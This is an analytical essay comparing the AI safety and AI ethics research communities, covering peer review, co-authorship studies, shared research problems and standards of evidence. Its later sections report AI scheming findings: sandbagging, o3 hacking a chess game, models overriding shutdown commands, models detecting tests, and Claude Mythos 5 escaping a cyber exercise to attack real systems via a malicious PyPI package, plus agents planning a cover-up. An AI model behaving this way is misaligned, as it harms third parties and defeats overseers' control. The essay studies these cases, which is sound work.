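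The term would also fit cardiologists, and it doesn't imply that the community's claims are false. How much the shared values should worry an outsider depends on the kind of claim. When a safety researcher publishes an experiment with its code, a sceptic can run it again, so the researcher's beliefs about the far future hardly matter. But nobody can repeat the calculation behind her claim that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, so readers have to rely on her judgement. Ahmed and colleagues' findings therefore matter more for forecasts than for experiments. Their study can't show whether the AI ethics community is any less close-knit, because they chose not to examine it in depth.

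### Who checks the work

Celia Ford argues in Transformer that AI safety researchers have cut themselves off from scrutiny. Many post their findings first, or only, on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a newcomer needs "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough. Many of the field's non-profits depend on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism. In the San Francisco Bay Area, funders, researchers and company staff are often friends, housemates or partners.

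Ford is fairly close to the circle she criticizes, because Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, one of the largest donors in that circle. She also reports that researchers in natural language processing, an older branch of AI, complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with the conferences where those methods appeared. Other critics compare research on AI scheming to flawed studies of ape language in the 1970s.

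Company researchers face a different kind of check. A former OpenAI employee told Ford that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, and that their comments were mostly about appearances. A former researcher there said the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. Such review may keep evidence of danger out of print, whereas groupthink in a close-knit community that expects catastrophe may lead it to overstate the danger. Outsiders don't know how large either bias is, so readers can't assume that the two cancel out.

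The usual defence of publishing without peer review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to a delay of years in other fields. Peer review in computer science also has serious problems. Overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviews, and a major conference has had to condemn the practice. Burrell and Metcalf, whose journal issue included Ahmed's article, also argue that a few wealthy industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science papers (quoted in Hendrix).

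Speed is a good reason to post a paper before review but not to skip review altogether, since researchers can do both. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, went online in January 2025, and a journal published it that September. Other researchers could use it in the meantime. In 2023 David Krueger, a professor of AI, listed three reasons that colleagues outside universities had given him for avoiding traditional venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were busy with things they would rather do. The first reason suggests insularity, and only the last has much to do with time.

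Several Transformer readers replied that the article was unfair. One wrote that most MATS scholars do publish at a main conference. Another called the critique "a few years out of date", because training programmes now recruit well beyond effective altruism and governments, universities and start-ups all do safety research. Neither gave figures, but the field is probably less closed than it was, given the growth in applications.

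Openness to criticism is harder to measure than publication. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp inadvertently tested it with a paper arguing that existential-risk research lacked a rigorous and safe method. More than 20 people reviewed the paper, which went through 28 versions. Cremer wrote afterwards that they had lost sleep, friends and collaborators. Senior scholars warned them privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost them funding, and some people tried to prevent publication. Cremer noticed that reviewers' hostility depended above all on how strongly they identified with effective altruism. Ideas closer to the prevailing view had spread with almost no peer-reviewed support.

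This is one side's account, with no opponents named, and it concerns existential-risk research in general. Cremer also says that many effective altruists judged the paper on its arguments and helped improve it. William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, replied publicly that the story pained him and that he would be excited to fund detailed criticism. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the warnings about funding were justified. But even a mistaken warning can do harm, because a young researcher who expects to lose a grant may never write a critical paper.

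### Building on results and correcting errors

Interpretability has good examples of results that build on each other. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers introduced the J-lens, a tool that reads out which concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. Another improvement, the R-lens, appeared on LessWrong. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, then combined the R-lens with changes of their own, mainly a way to discard noisy data. They reported that the result revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier tool. They released the code and asked readers to treat the work like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper". Here, informal publication helped people build on one another's work quickly.

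Researchers can check a tool that might mislead them, as they did with another of Anthropic's methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn the model's internal numbers into a written description, and a second copy to recover the numbers from the description. The training does not directly reward true explanations, so a description could in principle carry the right information in words that mean something else to a human reader. The researchers therefore compared what the descriptions revealed with the results of other methods. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

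The clearest admission of error came from Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues wrote that they had made "significant tactical errors" in their work on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. They had spent much of 2024 on the method, judging progress by how accurately a few parts could reproduce the original activity, without knowing how much accuracy was enough. When they finally tried the method on practical tasks, some of their predictions failed. For instance, they had expected a classifier built from understandable parts to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't.

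The team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now tests its methods on tasks with a clear outcome. As an example to follow, it described Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, but researchers realised that it had become better at recognising tests. When interpretability researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with that recognition, misbehaviour rose to about 8%, which showed that the original result was falsely reassuring.

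Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning will miss more. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone needs to find out why.

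This is partly a response to new dangers, so it is weaker evidence of self-correction than DeepMind's account of failed predictions. The correction was also slow. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote *Safetywashing*, had called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers for it. A long-standing sceptic, commenting under DeepMind's essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, thanked Nanda for announcing the change because "most people pivot quietly."

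Researchers in AI safety correct one another, and *Safetywashing* came mostly from inside the field. But mistakes are unusually easy to find in interpretability, because researchers can test whether a method helps to detect a model's misbehaviour. They have no comparable test that could show next year that a forecast of extinction was mistaken.

### How AI ethics does on the same tests

AI ethics has the stronger record on outside review. It has its own established academic conferences, mainly FAccT and AIES, which AI safety lacked for years. AI ethics researchers also have more experience studying the people an AI system affects. Their results have built on each other, most obviously when Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* audit with more companies.

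AI safety's benchmarks are a mixed case. Ren and colleagues found that three common tests of bias had low correlations with capability, so companies can't raise those scores just by training a bigger model. But they warned that one part of BBQ, a popular bias test, mostly measured how well a model understood a question, and noted that Google DeepMind had reported that part as a measure of safety. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that models' overall accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to their reasoning than to other measures of bias. Companies were still using BBQ, and this accuracy score was often the only bias result they published with a new model.

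Researchers in explainable AI, a related field, had to correct a more basic assumption. They built tools to show why a system had reached a decision, expecting this transparency to help people use the system well. Bo and colleagues point out that when other researchers tested such explanations on people, they found that the explanations could make users trust the system too much and make worse decisions. This finding was important because transparency is a central principle of AI ethics, and it came from the kind of human study that technical researchers tend to undervalue.

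Critics also say that the principles of AI ethics change little in practice. A company can promise fairness without altering its product, partly because fairness has several incompatible measures and the promise doesn't specify which one engineers should equalise. The criticism is reasonable when there is only a principle. It is much less convincing when applied to the face-recognition audits, which measured a specific failure, or the Detroit settlement, which followed a lawsuit against a specific institution. A promise to develop AI safely is just as easy to make, and outsiders need the same kind of evidence before they believe it.

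## How separate the two groups of researchers are

AI safety and AI ethics have different conferences and habits, but their members could still work together often. Researchers can check this by counting co-authorships, which are on the public record. Roytburg and Miller (2025) made the first large count in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* and describe the result as a schism. Their figures show a division, though a milder one than "schism" suggests.

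### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published from 2020 to 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". On 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the search caught most of the relevant ones but had a false-positive rate of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore had a language model read each title and abstract and remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. On a sample of 120 papers, the model's decisions matched those of each of two human judges more than 90% of the time.

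Papers with terms from only the safety list and papers with terms from only the ethics list were almost equally common. Just 9.5% of the papers had terms from both lists.

Their main measure is *homophily*, the share of collaborations that are between people in the same group. In an invented network, Dina, Eli and Fay work on safety, while Gus, Hal and Ivy work on ethics. Each pair of safety researchers has written a paper together, which makes three collaborations. Gus has written with Hal, and Hal with Ivy, which makes two more. Fay has also written with Gus. Five of the six collaborations are within a group, so homophily is 5/6, or 83%. For safety alone it is 3/4 (75%), and for ethics alone 2/3 (67%). Both are lower than the overall figure because the collaboration between Fay and Gus is included in each group's count but only once in the total.

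The real network gives almost the same numbers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller found that homophily, the share of collaborations within one group, was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If these authors had chosen co-authors without regard to group, about half of their collaborations would have been within one group.

Most people in the network don't belong clearly to either group. Of the 4,564 authors, 27% had used only safety terms, 22% only ethics terms, and 51% both. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but they don't explain how they treated authors who had used both.

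Every author in the calculation seems to have had one of two labels, because the published figures are consistent with there being only two groups. If *c* collaborations cross between the groups, a figure of 73.5% for safety means 2.77*c* collaborations inside safety, and 68.2% for ethics means 2.14*c* inside ethics. The overall figure is then 4.91/5.91, or 83.1%, which matches the published one. Roytburg and Miller also cannot have simply left out authors who had used both kinds of terms, because homophily would then be 100% by definition. Suppose Fay had only ever used safety terms and Gus only ethics terms. They could not have written a paper together, because whichever terms it contained, at least one of them would then have a mixed record.

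Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned authors who had worked on both subjects to one group or the other. Every collaboration between the groups includes at least one such author, and many collaborations within a group may too. The 83.1% figure means that people who lean towards one subject mostly write with others who lean the same way.

The 51% figure also calls for some caution, because one term from the other group's list is enough to give an author a mixed record. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so someone who studies how banks explain loan decisions could count as mixed without any contact with safety researchers.

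The method also produces some homophily by itself. Authors get their labels from their papers, so four people who write two papers together and nothing else will have identical labels, which adds six collaborations inside a group. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also breaks the link between sharing papers and sharing labels, so the check doesn't measure how much of the homophily comes from the method. They don't give the homophily of another pair of subjects, such as computer vision and translation, so it is hard to say whether 83% is high for neighbouring subjects in computer science.

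Roytburg and Miller also measured how far apart people are. Co-authors are one step apart, and a co-author's co-author is two steps away.

| Pairs who can reach each other within | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of cross-group pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the group labels were shuffled, so the division makes some people harder to reach. But within five steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to reach a safety researcher than another ethics researcher. Ethics researchers seem to be loosely connected to each other as well as separate from safety researchers. Within seven steps, the rate for cross-group pairs differs from the average for same-group pairs by only one percentage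 point, which could easily be chance.

Contact between the two fields runs through a few people, but most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few very productive people connect many of the others. The best-connected 1% of authors, fewer than 50 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. They still lay on 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled to remove any real division, so the division adds only about five percentage points. There is better evidence that productive people work with the other field more than their colleagues do, since homophily rose to 90.7% when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors.

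These figures describe two research subjects, which are not quite the same as two camps. A paper on classifiers that handle unfamiliar images counts as safety and one on detecting hate speech counts as ethics, but many of the people who write such papers may have no opinion about extinction or about the people who predict it. Roytburg and Miller also left out journals, preprints and company reports, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears.

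### What the papers are about

Two groups can work on the same problems without writing papers together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for shared problems in 3,550 papers. For ethics, they used all 1,770 papers that FAccT and AIES had published since 2018. AI safety had no equivalent conference, so they started with the 383 papers from their earlier review and added 1,397 from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, RAND and MIRI. They left out blog posts.

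They then listed the risks and remedies that each field discusses. The ethics list had 60 kinds of risk and 79 kinds of remedy, and the safety list had 56 and 70. One of the two researchers read the title and abstract of every paper and assigned it up to three categories, first from its own field's list and then from both lists combined. They counted it as overlap when an ethics paper got a category from the safety list or a safety paper got one from the ethics list.

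Some risks appeared almost entirely in one field. Ethics papers covered bosses who manage staff by algorithm, companies that collect data without consent, and people who cannot appeal a program's decision. Safety papers covered outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signal, agents that collude, and AI systems that improve themselves. The two fields also differed in their remedies. Ethics researchers often invite the people a system affects to help design it, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost none of this in safety research. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, a method that did not appear in the ethics papers.

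Both fields were interested in opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and deliberate misuse, and both tried to teach machines what people value. But they often asked different questions about the same problem.

| Shared problem | Typical question in ethics papers | Typical question in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque systems | Can the person affected understand and use the explanation? | What is the model calculating, and can someone monitor it? |
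| Conditions that change after training | Does the system stay fair? | Does its performance drop? |
| Training data | Where did it come from, and who agreed to its use? | What does the model memorise? |
| Models that anyone can download | Who is liable for harm? | How could someone misuse them? |

Researchers in the two fields can use the same tools to study different questions. Safety researchers use autoencoders to find understandable concepts inside a model, and ethics researchers use them to find bias inside it.

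Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether the fields are converging. A program turned each title and abstract into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two texts with vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity between safety and ethics papers rose over the years. Most of the movement was on one side, with safety papers becoming more like the average ethics paper.

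Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that researchers increasingly use AI tools for their prose, which could partly explain the convergence by making all abstracts sound more alike. Another possible reason is that safety researchers who once studied game-playing agents now study chatbots, and a paper about chatbots will mention users, language and harmful text whatever its author cares about. The texts have become more similar, but this is weak evidence that the two groups have come to share priorities.

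The overlap between the lists is uncertain for other reasons. Only one person categorised the papers, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have chosen the same categories. Every AIES paper counted as ethics, although the founders of AIES had wanted it to cover value alignment as well. A safety paper presented there, such as one on machines that resist correction, would look like an ethics researcher's work on a safety problem, which exaggerates the overlap. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set aside work published under the name "sociotechnical AI safety", where they might have found the most overlap.

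### Four ways of handling the disagreement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which researchers deal with the tension between the fields.

*Radical confrontation* means trying to discredit the other side. At its best it exposes assumptions, such as those about whose evidence counts, but on blogs and social media it often turns into attacks on people's motives and puts newcomers off. *Disengagement* means declining to discuss the differences, perhaps by saying that one only does technical work. This avoids conflict but leaves caricatures uncorrected, such as that every safety researcher is a strong longtermist. *Compartmentalised coexistence* means sharing a conference or a committee but dividing up the work, so that one group handles fairness and the other alignment. Problems that fall between the two can then be overlooked, and each group may repeat work the other has already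 done. *Critical bridging* means cooperating on chosen problems while being open about the disagreements that remain.

They favour critical bridging, by which they mean getting people from the two communities to work on shared problems. They don't propose merging the communities or reconciling their moral views, which they think would first need serious sociological research. Working on shared problems is easier, since a longtermist and a critic of longtermism may both want to know whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect that cooperation on problems will eventually bring the communities closer too.

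Their review of papers shows that the two groups share problems, but it doesn't compare the four approaches or show that bridging gets better results. Coexistence is often sensible, because specialists know their own subject best. The case for bridging is strongest where solving one group's problem makes the other's worse. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from helping to make weapons might also refuse more harmless questions from people who write in a minority dialect, and a safety team that measured only blocked attacks wouldn't notice. Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark for this kind of case, which would test whether a model can resist attempts to defeat its safeguards while treating different groups of people fairly. Cooperation is harder where the two groups of researchers want incompatible remedies, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open how to settle those cases.

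Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, think that talking about two sides is itself harmful. Political scientists call it *ideological sorting* when people's opinions on separate questions align into opposing sets. Someone who knows your view on one question can then guess your views on the others, and conflicts tend to get worse. Bristow and colleagues argue that views on AI haven't sorted this far. People who agree about extinction risk may disagree about whether companies should release their models openly, and groups such as security specialists, open-source developers and enthusiasts for faster progress fit neither stereotype.

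Bristow and colleagues want more "surprising validators", people who say in public when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. One example is Kasirzadeh, who signed both the extinction statement and the FAccT conference's statement on present harms. FAccT lists her on its steering committee, with affiliations to Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon. But the subject is sensitive enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld several of their references to protect the people concerned, and did not name anyone they thanked for commenting on the draft.

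### An association for both

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both "safe" and "ethical" in its name. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation and member, the association grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A steering committee led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell began work in May 2024, and the association became a non-profit that November. It now has more than 2,000 members.

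IASEAI held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris in February 2025. The OECD listed three Nobel laureates among the speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action, according to CAIP's *IASEAI '25* (2025), shortly before governments held their own AI summit in the city. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* reported more than 800 researchers from 65 countries at the second conference, held at UNESCO's Paris building in February 2026.

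The association has attracted people from both traditions. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is an affiliate, and Margaret Mitchell, who criticized the 2023 pause letter, sits on the association's council. The Future of Life Institute, which published that letter, recommended grants to the association of $1.85 million in February 2025 and $1.95 million in July 2026.

The Proceedings of the IASEAI Conference contain a similar mix, including a proposed treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence, a comparison of AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact, and the paper by Roytburg and Miller. But people can publish in the same volume without ever talking to each other, and Roytburg and Miller note that the association's call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Under Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's definitions, that would be coexistence.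 Papers written jointly by people from both groups would be a better sign of bridging, but nobody has yet counted how many the meetings have led to.

### What the researchers themselves report

Bo and colleagues recruited most of the participants in their August 2026 study through the association. They sorted the 93 people they surveyed by main discipline: 32 were technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 worked on governance and 10 on philosophy and ethical theory. Seventy-seven identified with more than one research area. Technical researchers reported working with other disciplines significantly less often than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. This fits the co-authorship data, though disciplines are not the same as camps, since an engineer, for example, can work on fairness.

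The participants also rated four risks: programmers losing their skills, small languages dying out because AI works best in large ones, biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring, and human extinction. They rated the last two as the most serious, and severity ratings did not differ significantly between disciplines. They thought the risk of biased decisions was more likely to have shown itself already, rating that likelihood 3.1 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.3 for extinction.

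The researchers in this sample did not divide into engineers who worried only about extinction and social scientists who worried only about bias. But people who go to a conference on safe and ethical AI probably already take both seriously. With around 30 people in each of the larger disciplines, the survey could also easily have missed a moderate difference between disciplines.

The disciplines disagreed more about how to study a risk. Participants rated the usefulness of methods that involve people, such as trying out a new feature with users, and methods that don't, such as an automated benchmark. Using a statistical model of the ratings, Bo and colleagues estimated that for a grave harm that is already happening, sociotechnical researchers rated the methods that involve people 0.74 points higher than the others on a five-point scale. Technical researchers rated them 0.42 points higher.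 For a grave future harm, the gaps shrink to 0.41 and 0.09, so technical researchers rated the two kinds of method almost equally.

Time, money and status partly explain why researchers stay apart, separately from their beliefs about AI. Participants named lack of time and lack of money as the biggest obstacles to studying people. One interviewee said that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to give up a $300,000 study after losing a grant. A woman in a theoretical research group avoided studying people because she feared her colleagues would think she was only there to do "'woman' research". A doctoral student who cared about social questions planned to fit them into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research to an unsympathetic supervisor.

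Interviewees appreciated having a joint conference but thought it still leaned towards safety. One said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another that the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". These remarks come from two of the 17 interviewees, and Bo and colleagues admit that people who are sceptical of studying human subjects were probably less likely to volunteer. They therefore think the real gap between disciplines is wider than the one they measured. They also warn against *human-washing*, in which researchers add human participants to a study for appearances, without the care needed to learn anything from them. Human-washing will become more common if conferences start to require studies with human participants before researchers know how to do them.

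### Whether cooperation would blunt criticism

Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers reject the idea of bringing the two groups together, or of finding value on both sides. They believe these researchers are a minority but give no count. Others would cooperate under certain conditions. Some ethics researchers, for example, first want safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real.

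The objection is that people who have to get along will stop saying things that need saying. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that they may undervalue confrontation by looking for common ground, particularly where a compromise would weaken the rules on AI or help a company look responsible. Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of face-analysis programs is a reason to take the objection seriously, since it seems to have worked by naming the companies. A working group that included those companies might have agreed on a better test and kept the results anonymous.

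Money could have a similar effect. An association that gets nearly $2 million at a time from the Future of Life Institute has a reason to be gentle with the institute, as a university department does with a large donor. That doesn't show that the association has withheld any criticism.

The objection is much stronger against merging the communities than against working on shared problems. Two researchers can test together whether a chatbot's safeguards fail more often in Swahili than in English, publish the answer, and still disagree in public about whether anyone should be building such systems. Keeping the joint work separate from that disagreement is harder when one of them works for the company that made the chatbot. An ethics researcher who wrote a paper with OpenAI's staff might have to put it through the in-house vetting that a former employee described, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru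 didn't need anyone's permission to publish.

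## What counts as evidence for a harm that has not happened

Two researchers can agree to test a chatbot together and still disagree about what evidence would show that AI might cause a catastrophe. Those who focus on documented harms give most weight to cases with identifiable victims, such as a man whom the police arrested because of a faulty face match. Those who fear catastrophe reply that nobody can wait for a record of an irreversible harm, because people could not recover from the first case and prevent the next.

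Ordinary practice supports both views. Courts require evidence of an injury before they award damages, but engineers judge whether a bridge is safe before it opens to traffic. They can rely on calculation because other engineers have checked the same equations against thousands of older bridges. Researchers have no earlier superintelligences to check their predictions against. People also need less evidence to investigate a risk than to take drastic measures against it.

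### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Records of harm | That a harm happened, and to whom | How many cases nobody recorded, and what a more capable system would do |
| Laboratory tests | That a model can behave in some way, and what makes it do so more or less often | How often it would behave that way outside the test |
| Theoretical argument | What follows if certain assumptions are true | Whether they are true of real systems |
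| Forecasts | What informed people expect | Whether they are right, until the date has passed |

A clean record is weaker evidence about rare disasters than it looks. If *n* independent, equally risky attempts have all succeeded, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the chance of failure on each attempt is below about 3/*n*. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought its model Claude might have reached the internet. It found break-ins but no catastrophe. By this rule, the chance of a catastrophe in each run is below about 1 in 47,000, which still allows for up to about 21 catastrophes in a million runs. The rule also assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, and people who fear more capable systems doubt that they will.

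### Laboratory tests and signing chimpanzees

Many laboratory tests look for *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that this research repeats the mistakes of an earlier search for human abilities in other minds. All 12 worked at the UK AI Security Institute, so they were not hostile to the subject.

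In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner took in an infant chimpanzee called Washoe, raised her like a child and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have invented a word, or just named the water and then the bird. Nobody could tell, because her teachers noted her most impressive signs without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

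The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to get similar results with a chimpanzee called Nim, but he documented every session and counted the signs. The videos showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. One of Nim's "sentences" consisted of 16 signs, nearly all of them repeated demands for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders abandoned the field.

Summerfield and colleagues find four faults in studies of scheming. One is that the studies rely on anecdotes. In a famous story, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who retell it usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't browse the web.

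Some studies also lack proper comparisons. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. That result is equally good evidence that models follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although the model may have just played badly. OpenAI's model o3 did try to hack the game, attempting to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.

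Summerfield and colleagues complain that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming. Many experiments give a model two conflicting goals inside a sinister story. A model told to recommend one dessert might also waver after learning that another was better, but nobody would be alarmed. This comparison does not fit some of the experiments, though. In one, models sometimes overwrote a command to shut down even when researchers had explicitly told them not to.

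The last fault is exaggerated language. Researchers have written that models "know" when someone is testing them. Their evidence is that the models can sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a program that can sort indoor photos from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors.

They want researchers to count how often a behaviour occurs, compare it with a suitable baseline and describe it in neutral words. They do not claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models, and they praise the field for publishing its data and code.

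People who run these tests answer the complaint about anecdotes by pointing out, reasonably, that one case is enough to show that something can happen. Researchers at Anthropic defend case studies as "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models". Once they have seen an agent alter a record or hide a change to some code, they can measure how often agents do it and build a safeguard. A single case can be a good start to a study, provided somebody does the counting afterwards.

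Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model in a fictional scenario to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster is not evidence of his character. But unlike an actor with a fake gun, an AI agent that treats its situation as fiction may be using real passwords.

The contrived stories that Summerfield and colleagues blame for alarming results can also make a model look too safe. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on invented scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had often written that it was probably in a test, so the company did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.

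### Theory and forecasts

When nobody can run a test, people have to argue from assumptions. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the assumptions behind claims that AI could escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe. They searched Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024 and found 233 items. After they removed duplicates and papers that mentioned the subject only in passing, 81 were left, and at least two of them read each one.

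Many of the papers treated AI as a rival to humans and took its success at games or benchmarks as a sign of general ability. A considerable share described dangerous AI as conscious, sentient or self-aware without showing how a machine could become so. Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritize.

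The critics are right about the papers that make claims about consciousness, but the main argument for catastrophic risk doesn't depend on machines being conscious. Their criticism about chips and money is more useful because it gives people something to check. David Thorstad, who wrote one of the few papers the critics praise, argues that growth in machine intelligence will run into physical limits and that research is becoming less productive. AI has progressed rapidly since then, and no such limit had stopped it by 2026, but there could still be one ahead. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion ought to be able to estimate roughly how many chips and power stations it would need.

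The review has weaknesses of its own. Bareis and colleagues mostly write "many" or "a considerable proportion" instead of giving numbers, so readers can't tell how common each assumption was. Their search left out the books, blogs and reports that contain much of the case for catastrophic risk. They also suggest that the investor Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of US policy, although he opposes slowing AI down. Even where they show that people have argued badly for a conclusion, the conclusion may still be true.

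Bareis and colleagues are especially suspicious of forecasts, because a number can make a guess look objective. The estimates in their sample differ enormously. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another, which Kirk-Giannini co-wrote, suggests that progress with language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%.

It is hard to find out which forecasters deserve trust. In an invented example, Mira puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10%, and Tom puts it at 1%. Ten years pass without one. Mira had given that outcome a 90% chance and Tom 99%, so someone who trusted them equally at the start should now favour Tom by only 52% to 48%.

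We can tell forecasters apart much faster by their predictions of nearer and more likely events. Suppose Mira had also given a 60% chance, and Tom 5%, that an AI agent would break into an outside company within a year. If that happened, the same observer should favour Mira by 92% to 8%. But we could learn much about catastrophe from her success only if break-ins are a step towards one, and we need a theory to decide whether they are.

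### When the tests reached the real internet

A year after Summerfield and colleagues asked for better evidence, their own institute produced some. It had asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Terrace introduced this kind of count to the study of chimpanzees, but here it applies to a model that had been instructed to carry out an attack.

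Anthropic examined some break-ins from its own testing in more depth. In four incidents, Claude was told during an outside partner's exercise that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. In the worst, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords or keys leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

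In July Anthropic mainly blamed the set-up. Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the company assumed it believed this. By September Anthropic's researchers had run comparisons much like those Summerfield and colleagues recommend. They changed the evidence available to Mythos 5 and restarted it from points in the transcript. Making the surroundings look more real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers gave separate copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the incident, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

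Anthropic concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue with its task. The company also admitted that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Summerfield and colleagues had warned that a model's written reasoning may not reveal how it reached its decision. Here, trusting that reasoning had made Claude look safer than it was.

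The break-ins are strong evidence that developers cannot yet predict how their models will behave, since Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of anything this severe. They are much weaker evidence that a model would try to take control of anything, because in all four incidents Claude kept to the exercise, worked alone and did not hide what it had done. OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face together and planned a cover-up, are more worrying.

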